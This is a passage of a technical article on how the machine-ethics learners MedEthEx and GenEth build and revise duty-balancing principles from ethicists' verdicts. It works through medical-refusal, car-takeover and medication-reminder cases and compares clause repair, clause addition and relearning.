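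The chemotherapy verdict is to try again to change the patient's mind, so the wrong case is accepting his refusal, (−2, −2, 2). The rule covers it, because its autonomy differential is 2. There are five ways to make the rule one step more specific:

| Change to the rule | Covers the transfusion case? | Covers the wrong case? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy favors the first action by at least 2 | Yes | Yes |
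| Add: nonmaleficence favors the first action by at least 1 | No | No |
| Add: beneficence favors the first action by at least 1 | No | No |
| Add: nonmaleficence favors the second action by 0 to 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Add: beneficence favors the second action by 0 to 4 | Yes | Yes |

Three of the changes keep the transfusion case, but none excludes the wrong case, so the search has to go a step further. Raising the autonomy minimum from 2 to 3 excludes the wrong case, which scores 2, and keeps the transfusion case, which scores 3. Tightening the limit on nonmaleficence from 4 to 3 fails because it excludes the transfusion case, where accepting the refusal is worse by 4 on that duty. Tightening the limit on beneficence fails for the same reason. The wrong case is worse by only 2 on each of these two duties, so any limit strict enough to exclude it would also exclude the transfusion case.

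The two verdicts add up to (−2, −2, 1), so no search is needed to find that autonomy is the only duty that separates them and that 3 is its only possible bound. "Autonomy ≥ 3" is also one of the four clauses in the finished MedEthEx rule.

The chemotherapy verdict itself, (2, 2, −2), meets another clause of the finished rule, "nonmaleficence ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −2". This clause must exclude the reverse of the transfusion case, (4, 4, −3). The chemotherapy case scores higher than that case only on autonomy, and only by 1, so the autonomy bound also has only one possible value. With these two clauses, the rule reproduces both verdicts and covers neither negative case.

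### Caps in the "favors" condition

The "favors" condition has a flaw when it names the second action. It is meant to let the first action be worse by a limited amount, but it also rejects cases where the first action is better.

Suppose one action is better than another by 4 on nonmaleficence, equal on beneficence, and better by 1 on autonomy. Its differentials are (4, 0, 1), so no duty counts against it. The table below shows the finished rule with "favors" conditions, so each negative bound above −4 becomes a range that ends at 0.

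| Clause, as lower bounds | Why (4, 0, 1) fails under "favors" |
|---|---|
| (−4, −4, 3) | Autonomy is 1 and must be at least 3 |
| (−1, −3, −1) | Nonmaleficence is 4 and must be between −1 and 0 |
| (1, −4, −2) | Autonomy is 1 and must be between −2 and 0 |
| (−4, 3, −2) | Beneficence is 0 and must be at least 3 |

The action fails every clause, and so does the reverse pair, (−4, 0, −1), so the rule recommends neither action. If the two actions were equal on autonomy, the differentials would be (4, 0, 0), which meets the third clause in the table. The rule therefore stops recommending the better action when that action is also better on autonomy.

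The flaw probably caused no problems in MedEthEx's dilemma, where health and autonomy usually favor different actions. It would matter more in a domain where several duties can favor the same action.

Pure lower bounds remove the flaw, because a gain on any duty can never make an action fail a clause. The second and third clauses in the table both cover (4, 0, 1) if they are read as lower bounds. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, define principles in this form and apply one to an eldercare robot with six possible actions and seven duties. The robot uses the principle to sort its actions and performs the top one, so it needs a principle that covers an action with nothing against it.

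## Relaxing a bound or adding a clause

Raising a bound can only shrink the region that a principle covers. If an ethicist prefers an action and no clause covers the case, the region has to grow. The program can lower the bounds of an existing clause until it covers the missed case, or add a new clause.

### Testing a relaxed clause

*Relaxing* a clause means that wherever the missed case falls short of a lower bound, the bound drops to the case's differential on that duty. The other bounds stay the same. The program may keep the relaxed clause only if no negative case meets all of its bounds. This test isn't in the Andersons' papers, but it follows from the form of the clauses.

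The test succeeds on a hypothetical verdict about a driver who is mildly over the speed limit. Anderson and Anderson included this case, which wasn't a training case, when they tested the driving principle on a panel of ethicists, but they don't print its degrees. Suppose the right answer is to leave the driver in control, with differentials of (0, 0, 2, −2, 0) for collision, lane, autonomy, speed and harm. Clause 5 of the finished principle requires at least −1 on every duty except collision, so the case fails it only on speed. Relaxing the clause lowers its speed bound to −2, so that it covers the case.

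No negative case meets the relaxed clause. The reverses of Case 1, Case 3 and the new verdict fail on autonomy. The reverse of Case 2 fails on lane, and the reverses of Cases 4 and 6 fail on harm. The reverse of Case 5 still fails on speed, because −4 is below −2. The program can therefore keep the relaxed clause.

This verdict also requires a higher speed bound in clause 4 (speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1), which wrongly favors taking control from the slightly speeding driver. Among the training cases, only Case 5, the driver far over the limit, depends on this clause. Case 5 has a speed differential of 4, while the slightly speeding driver's is 2, so raising the bound to 3 excludes the slower driver and still covers Case 5. The revised principle gives the right result in both cases and has no more clauses than before.

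Relaxing a bound often fails, though. Before GenEth learned Case 5, its principle had three clauses, and none covered taking control from the speeding driver (0, 0, −2, 4, 0). The table shows what relaxing each clause would have done.

| Clause after four cases | Relaxed to cover Case 5 | Does the reverse of Case 1 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| lane ≥ 1 | lane ≥ 0 | Yes |
| collision ≥ 1 | collision ≥ 0 | Yes |
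| lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −3 | lane ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −3 | Yes |

The reverse of Case 1, taking control from a driver who is only steering around an object, has differentials of (0, 0, −2, 0, 0). Any of the three relaxed clauses would have favored taking control in that situation, so Case 5 needed its own clause.

A relaxed clause is a least general generalization, which covers everything required of it and as little else as possible. Idestam-Almquist notes in *Generalization of Clauses under Implication* that a least general generalization is consistent with the negative examples whenever any consistent generalization exists. This holds for lower bounds because any clause that covers the missed case and everything the old clause covered must have bounds at or below the relaxed ones, so it also covers any negative case that the relaxed clause covers. If the relaxed clause covers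 a negative case, enlarging the old clause in a different way will not solve the problem.

If relaxing a clause makes it cover a negative case, a different clause might still work, because the program only has to keep covering the cases that ethicists have decided, not everything the old clause covered. In Case 6, for example, a person is in front of the car, and the differentials are (0, 0, −2, 0, 2). Relaxing "collision ≥ 1" to cover this case gives "collision ≥ 0", which also covers the reverse of Case 1, a negative case. But only Case 4, the hay bale, depended on the collision clause, and "harm ≥ 1" covers Cases 4 and 6 without covering any negative case.

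One clause can cover a group of decided cases if no negative case meets the bounds set by the group's lowest differential on each duty. For Cases 4 and 6 these bounds are (0, 0, −2, 0, 2), and no negative case meets them. If a negative case does meet a group's bounds, the group has to be split. *Least Generalizations and Greatest Specializations of Sets of Clauses* describes this option for logical rules in general, which is to divide the positive examples into subsets and generalize each subset separately.

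The system can always add a clause if the verdicts pass the earlier test that adds them in pairs. At worst, it can use the missed case's own differentials as the new clause's bounds.

### How GenEth makes a principle grow

GenEth's published procedure never relaxes a clause. It only raises bounds within a clause, and it extends the principle to more cases only by adding clauses. It starts a clause with the lowest possible bound on every duty, so that the clause covers every pair of actions in both directions. It then raises the bounds until the clause covers no negative cases. If this also excludes some positive cases, GenEth adds another clause with the lowest possible bounds and raises them until the new clause covers at least one of the remaining positive cases and no negative ones. It sets the newly covered cases aside and repeats the process until no positive cases remain.

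*Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) calls a search top-down if it starts with a rule that is too general and specializes it, and bottom-up if it starts with one that is too specific and generalizes it. GenEth builds each clause top-down, but relaxing a clause is a bottom-up step.

The direction affects how many cases a new clause covers. A bottom-up clause for Case 5 would start at (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) and cover only pairs that are at least as good on every duty. GenEth's clause for the same case, "speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1", covers far more. Because it has no collision bound, it would favor taking control to reduce speeding by 1 even if doing so were worse by 4 on collision. The bottom-up clause is safer but would rarely apply to a new dilemma.

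The algorithm in *Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models* (2025) collects sets of rules that cover the positive examples, then adds patches to block any negative examples those rules also cover. The patches work because an extra rule in that kind of logic program can cancel a conclusion. A pair of actions satisfies a GenEth principle by meeting any one clause, so adding a clause can't cancel a conclusion. An exception therefore has to be made by raising a bound in the clause that gives the wrong answer.

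### Widening a scale

If a clause doesn't restrict a duty, GenEth still stores a bound for it, the lowest differential on the duty's scale. This bound does go down from one principle to the next when an ethicist widens the scale, because the old value no longer means "no constraint".

Case 4, the hay bale case, widened the scale. Degrees had run from −1 to 1 and differentials from −2 to 2, but this case needed degrees of −2 and 2 for harm and −2 for collision, so the differentials for both duties now ran from −4 to 4. Written out in full, the old clause "lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1" was (−2, −1, −1, −2, −2), where each −2 was the minimum and so excluded nothing. On the wider scale, the −2 for harm would reject any action worse by 3 or 4 on harm, a condition no ethicist had asked for.

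An outdated minimum can also hide a mistake. The reverse of Case 4, leaving the driver in control, has the values (−1, 0, 2, 0, −4), and the old clause wrongly covers it. If the harm bound stayed at −2, the clause would no longer cover it, and the principle would appear to select neither action in Case 4 when it had in fact selected the wrong one. To keep its original meaning, the clause needs a minimum of −4 on both widened duties.

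GenEth avoids the problem because it generates a new starting principle after each case, using the current scales. For Case 4, Anderson and Anderson print the starting bounds as (−4, −2, −2, −2, −4) and the learned clauses as follows:

- (−4, 1, −2, −4, −4), which means lane ≥ 1.
- (−4, −1, −1, −4, −3), which means lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −3.
- (1, −2, −2, −4, −4), which means collision ≥ 1.

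The speed bound is −2 in the starting list but −4 in all three clauses, even though the paper reports no change to the speed scale at this point. Perhaps the lists come from a run that included Case 5, which needs a wider speed scale. The discrepancy is harmless because neither bound excludes anything when no speed differential can be below −2.

A program that revised a saved principle would have to update the minimums itself, which it could do reliably if it acted as soon as the scale changed. At that point, any bound still equal to the old minimum must be unrestricted, because a bound that the program has raised is at least 1 above the minimum. Later, a bound of −2 might be one the program had raised to that value on the wider scale, and the program could no longer distinguish it from an old minimum. Bounds raised before the change need no adjustment, because the earlier cases keep their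 degrees.

### Medication reminders, from one clause to four

In GenEth's 2013 dialogue with an ethicist about a system that reminds patients to take medication, the principle grows over four verdicts. Anderson and Anderson print the principle after each verdict but leave out many of the differentials. In the table, unprinted values are assumed to be 0.

| Case | Situation | Right action | Differentials (harm, benefit, autonomy, interaction) | Assumed to be 0 |
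|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | The patient refuses a drug and will come to harm without it | Notify | (2, 0, −2, 0) | Benefit, interaction |
| Comfort | The patient doesn't want a drug that would make them slightly more comfortable | Do not notify | (0, −2, 2, 0) | Harm, interaction |
| Symptoms | The patient doesn't want a drug that would make debilitating symptoms vanish | Notify | (0, 4, −2, 0) | Harm, interaction |
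| No response | The drug has a small benefit, and the patient doesn't respond to the reminder | Notify | (0, 2, −2, 2) | None |

The values for harm and autonomy in the harm case follow from the degrees that the user entered. Anderson and Anderson's *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* also prints (2, −2) for a case in which notifying prevents harm but overrides autonomy. The user entered an interaction value for the comfort case, but the paper doesn't print it. That value can't have been negative, because the reverse of the comfort case would then meet the final principle's interaction clause.

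After the harm case, the principle was a single clause, "harm ≥ −1". GenEth then prompted the user for a case in which not notifying is right, and the user entered the comfort case. After the user added autonomy as a duty, GenEth had them rescore the harm case, where notifying was worse by 2 on autonomy.

The old clause covers the comfort case and its reverse, since both have a harm differential of 0. No single clause can reproduce both verdicts. The lowest differentials across the two cases are (0, −2, −2) for harm, benefit and autonomy, and the reverse of the comfort case, (0, 2, −2), meets all of them. GenEth's new principle had two clauses:

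harm ≥ 1

or (harm ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1)

The harm clause needs a bound of 1 because the reverse of the comfort case has a harm differential of 0. This means the system should notify the overseer to prevent harm and otherwise respect the patient's wishes.

Neither clause mentioned benefit, so GenEth prompted the user for a case in which the right action does better on that duty. The user entered the symptoms case and widened the benefit scale to avoid a contradiction with the comfort case. The two-clause principle gives the wrong answer in the symptoms case because notifying, (0, 4, −2), satisfies neither clause, while not notifying, (0, −4, 2), satisfies the autonomy clause.

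Relaxing either clause to cover notifying would fail. The harm clause would become "harm ≥ 0" and the autonomy clause would become "harm ≥ −1", and the reverse of the comfort case meets both. GenEth instead produced a principle with three clauses:

harm ≥ 1

or benefit ≥ 3

or (harm ≥ −1 and benefit ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1)

The new clause's bound of 3 excludes the reverse of the comfort case, and the autonomy clause's new benefit bound of −3 excludes the reverse of the symptoms case. The autonomy clause is stricter even though its benefit bound fell from −2 to −3, because the scale is now wider and −2 meant "no constraint" on the narrow scale.

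Anderson and Anderson say this principle gives responses equivalent to those of the principle they found in their earlier medical work. The fourth verdict, on the unresponsive patient, went beyond that work. After the user added interaction as a duty, notifying had differentials of (0, 2, −2, 2), which satisfy none of the three clauses. Not notifying had differentials of (0, −2, 2, −2), which satisfy the autonomy clause because that clause had no bound on interaction yet.

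Relaxing fails again for every clause. The harm bound would drop from 1 to 0, the benefit bound from 3 to 2, or the autonomy bound from −1 to −2, and in each case the reverse of the comfort case would meet the relaxed clause. The final principle has four clauses:

harm ≥ 1

or interaction ≥ 1

or benefit ≥ 3

or (harm ≥ −1 and benefit ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1 and interaction ≥ −1)

If the value is 0, as assumed, the reverse of the comfort case misses the interaction clause's bound by 1. The autonomy clause's bound of −1 rules out failing to notify the overseer about the unresponsive patient but still covers the comfort case.

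### A new clause and an exception

The last two verdicts changed the principle in the same way. In both cases, the principle had favored the wrong action because of its autonomy clause. The revision added a clause for the duty that should have taken priority and made an exception for that duty in the autonomy clause. The system now notifies the overseer if a considerable benefit is at stake, and it respects the patient's wishes unless doing so would mean losing a considerable benefit.

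The same duty can be used to cover one action in a new clause and exclude the other from the old clause, because swapping the actions reverses the sign of the duty's differential. In the symptoms case, benefit is 4 for notifying and −4 for not notifying. The new clause can therefore cover notifying with a positive benefit bound, and the old clause can exclude not notifying with a negative one. Exceptions collect in the autonomy clause because these verdicts have contradicted only that clause. The harm clause has no exceptions, so it still favors preventing harm however much benefit is lost.

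The new clause and the exception can use different duties. In driving Case 4, taking control was better on both collision and harm. GenEth added the clause "collision ≥ 1" but put the exception, "harm ≥ −3", in the autonomy clause. Preventing harm could then stop the principle from favoring the driver, but it couldn't justify taking control.

That is why no clause covered taking control in Case 6, where doing so prevents harm to a person but makes no difference to collision. Adding the clause "harm ≥ 1" for Case 4 would also have covered Case 6, although the exception would still have needed a higher bound.

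## Which clause is changed, and whether the old principle is kept

A principle is true of a pair of actions if at least one of its clauses is. If the principle covers a negative case, every clause that covers the case has to change, because any clause left unchanged would keep the wrong ranking in place. If the principle misses a positive case, only one clause needs to cover it, which can be any existing clause or a new one.

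*Multistrategy Theory Revision* (Esposito, Semeraro and colleagues, 2000) describes the same asymmetry in INTHELEX, a program that learns logical rules from examples and revises them as more arrive. If the rules cover a negative example, INTHELEX specializes all the clauses responsible. If they fail to cover a positive example, it generalizes an existing clause or adds new ones.

### Finding the clauses at fault

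A verdict can contradict two clauses at once. In a constructed dilemma, a driver is drifting slightly and is a little over the speed limit, and the ethicist would leave the driver in control. The differentials for collision, lane, autonomy, speed and harm are (0, −1, 2, −2, 0). The negative case, (0, 1, −2, 2, 0), meets both clause 1 of the finished driving principle (lane ≥ 1) and clause 4 (speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1).

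Clause 1 must still cover Case 2, the weaving driver. Case 2 scores higher than the negative case only on lane, so the clause's lane bound has to rise to 2. Clause 4 must still cover Case 5, the driver far over the limit, so its speed bound has to rise to 3 or 4. If the program raised only one of these bounds, the principle would still favor taking control. The program also can't delete either clause, because no other clause covers Case 2 or Case 5.

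In a principle of this form, the program can easily find the clauses at fault by substituting the negative case into each clause and checking which are true. Logic programs in general are harder to debug because one rule's conclusion can be another rule's condition, so a wrong answer could come from any rule in the chain.

Early work on revising logical theories dealt with that more general setting. In *An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts*, Shapiro based an incremental learning algorithm on Karl Popper's account of science, in which a conjecture stands until a fact refutes it. As van der Laag and Nienhuys-Cheng explain in *Subsumption and Refinement in Model Inference*, Shapiro's system replaces a hypothesis that is too general with a logically weaker one. Raising a bound in a clause is a simple case, because the clause then implies less about which actions are preferable.

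### How much room there is to relax a clause

In the published principles, the program has almost no choice about which clause to relax. The driving principle has nine bounds, and the table shows what happens if the program lowers each one by 1 and leaves the others unchanged.

| Clause | Bound after lowering | A negative case that the clause would then cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lane ≥ 0 | Reverse of Case 1 |
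| 2 | collision ≥ 0 | Reverse of Case 1 |
| 3 | harm ≥ 0 | Reverse of Case 1 |
| 4 | speed ≥ 0 | Reverse of Case 1 |
| 4 | harm ≥ −2 | Reverse of Case 3 |
| 5 | lane ≥ −2 | Reverse of Case 2 |
| 5 | autonomy ≥ −2 | Reverse of Case 1 |
| 5 | speed ≥ −2 | None |
| 5 | harm ≥ −2 | Reverse of Case 6 |

Only the speed bound in clause 5 can be lowered. MedEthEx's four clauses, read as lower bounds, contain eight restrictions, and none can be lowered because reducing any one by 1 makes its clause cover the reverse of a training case. Neither result appears in the Andersons' papers, but both follow directly from the published cases.

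A program that raises bounds only as far as necessary leaves each one just above a negative case, so lowering a bound lets that case back in. Relaxing failed for Case 5 and for all the medication verdicts for this reason. It can succeed only where a bound is higher than the verdicts require. Clause 5's speed bound is −1, although −3 would have been enough to exclude the reverse of Case 5, and Anderson and Anderson don't explain the difference.

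When a principle's clauses are as general as possible, a missed case always requires a new clause or a new division of the old cases among clauses. The main choice is which duties the new clause restricts, such as collision or harm after Case 4.

### Repairing the principle for mild speeding

The mild-speeding verdict requires a change to the one loose bound. The earlier repair for that constructed case, (0, 0, 2, −2, 0), lowered clause 5's speed bound from −1 to −2 and raised clause 4's from 1 to 3, which kept the principle at five clauses. Clause 5's bound could also have been −3, or clause 4's could have been 4, but at −4 clause 5 would cover the reverse of Case 5.

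These bounds can be combined in four ways, all of which reproduce the seven verdicts. The combinations differ on a driver who is speeding more than mildly but less than the driver in Case 5. In another constructed case, taking control from this driver has differentials of (0, 0, −2, 3, 0).

| | Clause 5 has speed ≥ −2 | Clause 5 has speed ≥ −3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Clause 4 has speed ≥ 3** | Take control | Each action ranks above the other |
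| **Clause 4 has speed ≥ 4** | Neither action ranks above the other | Leave the driver in control |

A program that changes each bound as little as possible, treating the two clauses separately, would choose 3 and −2. It would therefore take control, even though no ethicist has said that it should.

The program could also leave clause 5 alone and add a clause, starting with the lowest bound on every duty. Four of the negative cases then determine the result, because the new case scores higher than each of them on only one duty:

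- The reverse of Case 1 requires autonomy ≥ −1.
- The reverse of Case 2 requires lane ≥ −1.
- The reverse of Case 5 requires speed ≥ −3.
- The reverse of Case 6 requires harm ≥ −1.

The new clause is clause 5 with its speed bound lowered to −3. It covers everything the old clause 5 covers, so one of the principle's six clauses is now redundant. Dutra and Rodrigues (2024), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems, 23/24*, describe this side effect in Aleph, another inductive logic programming system, where the best new clause may make other clauses redundant. A program that extends a principle by adding clauses therefore needs to delete the redundant ones, or the principle will become longer than its verdicts require.

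### MedEthEx keeps its clauses

MedEthEx revises the clauses it already has. Anderson and colleagues call these clauses somewhat speculative because a clause can extend well below the training case that produced it. The program treats every case in this extra space as positive and modifies the clause if a negative case turns up there.

When a clause needs another restriction, the program first tries restricting the duties on which the right action does better. It is also biased toward restricting as few duties as possible, so that a clause can cover more cases that nobody has judged. Anderson and colleagues say that this bias shows in three of the four finished clauses, and that other sets of clauses could also cover all the positive cases.

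The bias probably made little difference to the final result, though. The remaining clause, with corner (−1, −3, −1) for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, comes from a patient who refuses a medicine that could only ease some symptoms of a virus, because he has heard untrue rumors about its safety. So little is at stake that the doctor should accept the refusal, and the differentials are (0, −2, 2). Three negative cases determine the clause:

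| Negative case | Differentials | Only duty that can exclude it | Lowest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal of chemotherapy | (−2, −2, 2) | Nonmaleficence | −1 |
| Accept a depressed patient's refusal of surgery that could vastly improve his life | (0, −4, 2) | Beneficence | −3 |
| Try again to persuade the patient with the virus | (0, 2, −2) | Autonomy | −1 |

These are exactly the published bounds. Each of the other three training cases also has only one most general clause, which is the published one. Once all four verdicts were available, a program seeking the most general clause for each case therefore had no alternatives to choose between by preference.

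Preferences matter more when there are fewer verdicts. Suppose the program has verdicts only for the chemotherapy case, (2, 2, −2), and the first training case, in which a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds, (−4, −4, 3). The clause that covers the chemotherapy case has to exclude the reverse of that case, and a bound on either nonmaleficence or beneficence would exclude it. Neither preference breaks the tie, because trying again is better by 2 on both duties and either bound would restrict one more duty.

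If the program chose beneficence, it would later have to add a nonmaleficence bound of 1 to match the virus verdict. That bound excludes the reverse of the chemotherapy case by itself, so the beneficence bound would become redundant. A program that only raises bounds would keep it anyway. The finished principle has no such redundant bound, but a program that repairs clauses one verdict at a time can easily accumulate them.

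### GenEth starts again

GenEth discards its principle after every verdict and relearns it from all the stored cases. Anderson and Anderson report that it did so even for Case 3, the hospital run, which the old principle already covered.

In the published examples, starting again looks a lot like repairing the old principle, since most clauses return with the same bounds or slightly higher ones. But their order changes, and the autonomy clause is printed first after two driving cases, second after four and last after six. If a car's log recorded only that "clause 2" had justified an action, a later reader would need to know which version of the principle the car was using.

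The 2013 and 2014 papers state that GenEth raises the bounds systematically, but they don't give the order in which it tries the duties, so readers cannot work out exactly what the program would learn from the mild-speeding verdict. If every clause came out as general as the seven verdicts allow, the learned principle would differ from the repaired one in an important way.

Clause 4 of the six-case principle needs its harm bound only to exclude the reverse of the hospital run, which has a speed differential of 2. The mild-speeding verdict raises the speed bound to 3, which excludes that case too. A program that repairs the clause keeps the harm bound, because it has no reason to touch it. A program that starts again never adds it:

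| Method | Clause for speeding after seven verdicts |
|---|---|
| Repair the old clause | speed ≥ 3 and harm ≥ −1 |
| Start again | speed ≥ 3 |

Without the harm bound, the exception for drivers who may be trying to save a life covers only moderate speeding. In a constructed dilemma, a driver is far over the limit on the way to hospital, and taking control has differentials of (0, 0, −2, 4, −2). The repaired principle leaves this driver in control, because the harm bound (harm ≥ −1) rules out taking control and clause 3 (harm ≥ 1) favors not taking control. The relearned principle ranks each action above the other. An ethicist's lenient verdict about a driver slightly over the limit would therefore have weakened the protection for a driver trying to save a life.

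The repaired clause has its harm bound only because of the order in which the verdicts arrived, so this example supports repair less than it seems to. If the ethicist had judged mild speeding before the hospital run, the speed bound would already have been 3. The principle would then have matched the hospital verdict, and repair would also have produced "speed ≥ 3". Two hospitals or car makers that collected the same seven verdicts in different orders could therefore end up with different principles. Starting again avoids this problem if the program always processes the stored cases in the same order, such as alphabetically.

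A verdict on the fast hospital run would settle the matter. If the ethicist leaves the driver in control, the speed clause must exclude (0, 0, −2, 4, −2) and still cover Case 5, (0, 0, −2, 4, 0). The two cases differ only in harm, so both methods would then produce "speed ≥ 3 and harm ≥ −1". A program could run both methods and ask the ethicist about a dilemma on which they disagree. The Andersons don't propose this, but it would be a natural addition because GenEth already suggests kinds of cases that might refine the principle.

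### Withdrawn verdicts and the record behind a clause

Ethicists can change their minds, and GenEth's interface lets them edit or delete cases. Relearning the principle from scratch handles this well because the program learns only from the current cases. It also suits how GenEth acquires duties, since a new duty can change the scores of earlier cases, as autonomy did in Anderson and Anderson's medication dialogue.

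A withdrawn verdict is harder to handle for a program that repairs clauses. Suppose the ethicist withdraws the mild-speeding verdict after the program has raised clause 4's speed bound to 3. The principle still reproduces the other six verdicts, so it passes a test for completeness and consistency. The bound stays at 3 with no verdict to support it, and the principle no longer favors taking control from a driver who is slightly over the limit.

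Repairing a clause makes it easier to trace where it came from. MedEthEx produces each clause for a particular training case, and the clause stays linked to that case as the program modifies it. GenEth works out the link afresh by displaying every case for which a clause is true. This list always matches the current clause, but it doesn't show how the clause has changed.

Neither kind of record explains all the bounds. For clause 5 of the driving principle, GenEth's method would list only Case 1, which explains the autonomy bound. The other three bounds come from Cases 2, 5 and 6, which the list would omit because the clause doesn't cover them. Those omitted cases explain why the driver's autonomy doesn't always prevail.

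It would therefore make sense to store each bound with the negative cases that require it. A repair program could then lower a bound when the ethicist withdraws the verdict behind it. It could also detect that the harm bound in clause 4 had lost its original purpose and let the ethicist decide whether to keep it.

### Other ways to choose the change

*Refining Complete Hypotheses in ILP* introduces HYPER, a program that revises a whole set of clauses at once instead of repairing one clause at a time or starting again. GenEth builds its hypothesis clause by clause, an approach the paper criticizes partly because it can produce unnecessarily long hypotheses.

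For the mild-speeding verdict, a search over whole principles could compare the five-clause repair with the six-clause version and choose the shorter one. It could also choose the bounds in clauses 4 and 5 together, and so avoid the combination of 3 and −3 that gives contradictory rankings for the driver between mild and extreme speeding. A program that chooses each bound separately cannot detect that problem. Searching over whole principles takes more computation, but with five duties and a handful of cases this is unlikely to matter.

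*Refinement of First-Order Domain Theories* describes a program, FORTE, that gives the old rules more weight by looking for a "minimally revised" theory that is correct on the given examples. Applied to ethical principles, this goal would favor the repaired speed clause over the relearned one, because the repair changes only one bound, while relearning also removes the bound on harm. But it would give the old principle some authority apart from the verdicts. That is reasonable if ethicists have reviewed and approved the principle, but much less so if its bounds merely reflect the order in which the cases came in.

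Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, use an incremental learner called ILED to teach a customer service chatbot which answers are unethical. The trainer enters one exchange at a time. In the first, the chatbot claims without evidence that a product is a healthy way to lose weight, and the trainer marks the answer as unethical. The program's first rule is far too broad because it classifies every answer as unethical. But the program also stores a fuller description of the case with the rule, and this description includes the lack of evidence.

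In the second exchange, the chatbot gives an acceptable answer supported by evidence. The program narrows its rule by adding lack of evidence, which the stored description already includes, as a condition. In later exchanges, answers exploit emotions or spread false beliefs. The program then adds a second rule against spreading false beliefs and leaves the first unchanged.

A duty-balancing program could use the same idea by storing the lowest differential on each duty among the cases that a clause covers. Clause 3 of the driving principle covers Cases 3, 4 and 6, whose lowest differentials are (0, 0, −2, −2, 2). From these values alone, the program could determine that it can raise the harm bound to 2 but can't restrict autonomy at all, because −2 is already the minimum on that scale. To relax a clause or add one, it would still have to check the negative cases, because the stored values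 don't show which cases the clause must exclude.

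## How clauses multiply as cases accumulate

A principle usually needs more clauses when it has to reproduce more verdicts. GenEth adds them with a covering loop, which builds a clause, sets aside the cases it covers, and repeats until no cases remain.

Each clause must cover at least one remaining case, so each pass through the loop removes at least one case, and N verdicts can produce at most N clauses. Anderson and Anderson state the coverage requirement only for the second clause onwards. The first clause needs it too, because the program could otherwise raise that clause's bounds until it covered no cases, leaving a useless clause in addition to up to N useful ones.

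The table shows how close GenEth comes to this limit. A lower bound counts as a condition only if it excludes something, so "speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1" is one clause with two conditions.

| Verdicts so far | Driving: clauses | Driving: conditions | Medication: clauses | Medication: conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
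| 5 | Not printed | Not printed | – | – |
| 6 | 5 | 9 | – | – |

Each medication verdict added a clause. In the driving example, Case 3 added none because the principle already matched its verdict. Conditions increase faster than clauses because a verdict often adds both a new clause and an exception to an old one.

In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson and colleagues report that MedEthEx learned four clauses from four training cases.

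All these examples are small. The panel test of GenEth used 17 training cases across four domains, with no more than six in any domain. The published counts therefore can't show how long a principle would be after fifty verdicts, but the form of the clauses shows what makes it longer.

### When cases can share a clause

The number of clauses depends on which cases can share one. A group of cases can share a clause if and only if no negative case matches or exceeds the group's lowest differential on every duty.

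Adding a case to a group can only reduce the group's lowest values, which makes them easier for a negative case to reach. So if two cases can't share a clause, no larger group that contains both can share one either. Therefore, if a set of verdicts includes four cases and no two of them can share a clause, the principle needs at least four clauses.

### MedEthEx with four cases

MedEthEx is small enough to check completely. Its four training cases were all mentioned earlier: the antibiotic refused on religious grounds, the medicine for a virus, the chemotherapy, and the surgery refused by a depressed patient. That patient has a large noncancerous growth on his face that has damaged his career and social life, and he has resigned himself to being an outcast. The lists below give nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy in that order.

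| Case | Try again | Accept the refusal | Verdict | Differentials | Clause learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | (2, 2, −1) | (−2, −2, 2) | Accept | (−4, −4, 3) | autonomy ≥ 3 |
| Virus | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | Accept | (0, −2, 2) | nonmaleficence ≥ −1 and beneficence ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1 |
| Chemotherapy | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | Try again | (2, 2, −2) | nonmaleficence ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −2 |
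| Surgery | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | Try again | (0, 4, −2) | beneficence ≥ 3 and autonomy ≥ −2 |

Accepting a refusal scores 2 on autonomy if the patient's decision is fully autonomous and 1 if it isn't. Trying again always scores −1. The scale's other two values, 0 and −2, don't occur, because the dilemma always involves autonomy but never involves forcing treatment on the patient.

Four cases form six pairs, and none of the pairs can share a clause:

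| Pair | Lowest values | A negative case that reaches them |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic and virus | (−4, −4, 2) | Reverse of chemotherapy, (−2, −2, 2) |
| Antibiotic and chemotherapy | (−4, −4, −2) | Reverse of virus, (0, 2, −2) |
| Antibiotic and surgery | (−4, −4, −2) | Reverse of virus |
| Virus and chemotherapy | (0, −2, −2) | Reverse of virus |
| Virus and surgery | (0, −2, −2) | Reverse of virus |
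| Chemotherapy and surgery | (0, 2, −2) | Reverse of virus |

MedEthEx therefore needs all four of its clauses, and no better search could have found a shorter principle.

The virus verdict accounts for most of this. Suppose the ethicist had given it last, which is a constructed order. Two clauses would have been enough for the first three verdicts:

autonomy ≥ 3

or (beneficence ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −2)

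The second clause covers both the chemotherapy and the surgery, but it also wrongly recommends trying again to persuade the patient with the virus. Excluding that case requires separate clauses for the chemotherapy and the surgery, and the virus case needs its own clause. This one verdict would have taken the principle from two clauses to four. A single verdict can add more than one clause, although a principle never needs more clauses than it has verdicts.

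### The 18 possible cases

Anderson and colleagues claim that these four cases were enough to produce a principle that also covers the other 14 possible cases of the dilemma. The total of 18 matches the scoring scheme if the two actions always have opposite scores on harm and on quality of life, as they do in all four training cases. The patient's refusal may risk no harm, some harm or severe harm. The treatment may improve the patient's quality of life not at all, somewhat or significantly. The refusal is either fully autonomous or not, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cases.

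If the refusal is fully autonomous, the principle always recommends accepting it. That takes care of nine cases. The other nine come out as follows:

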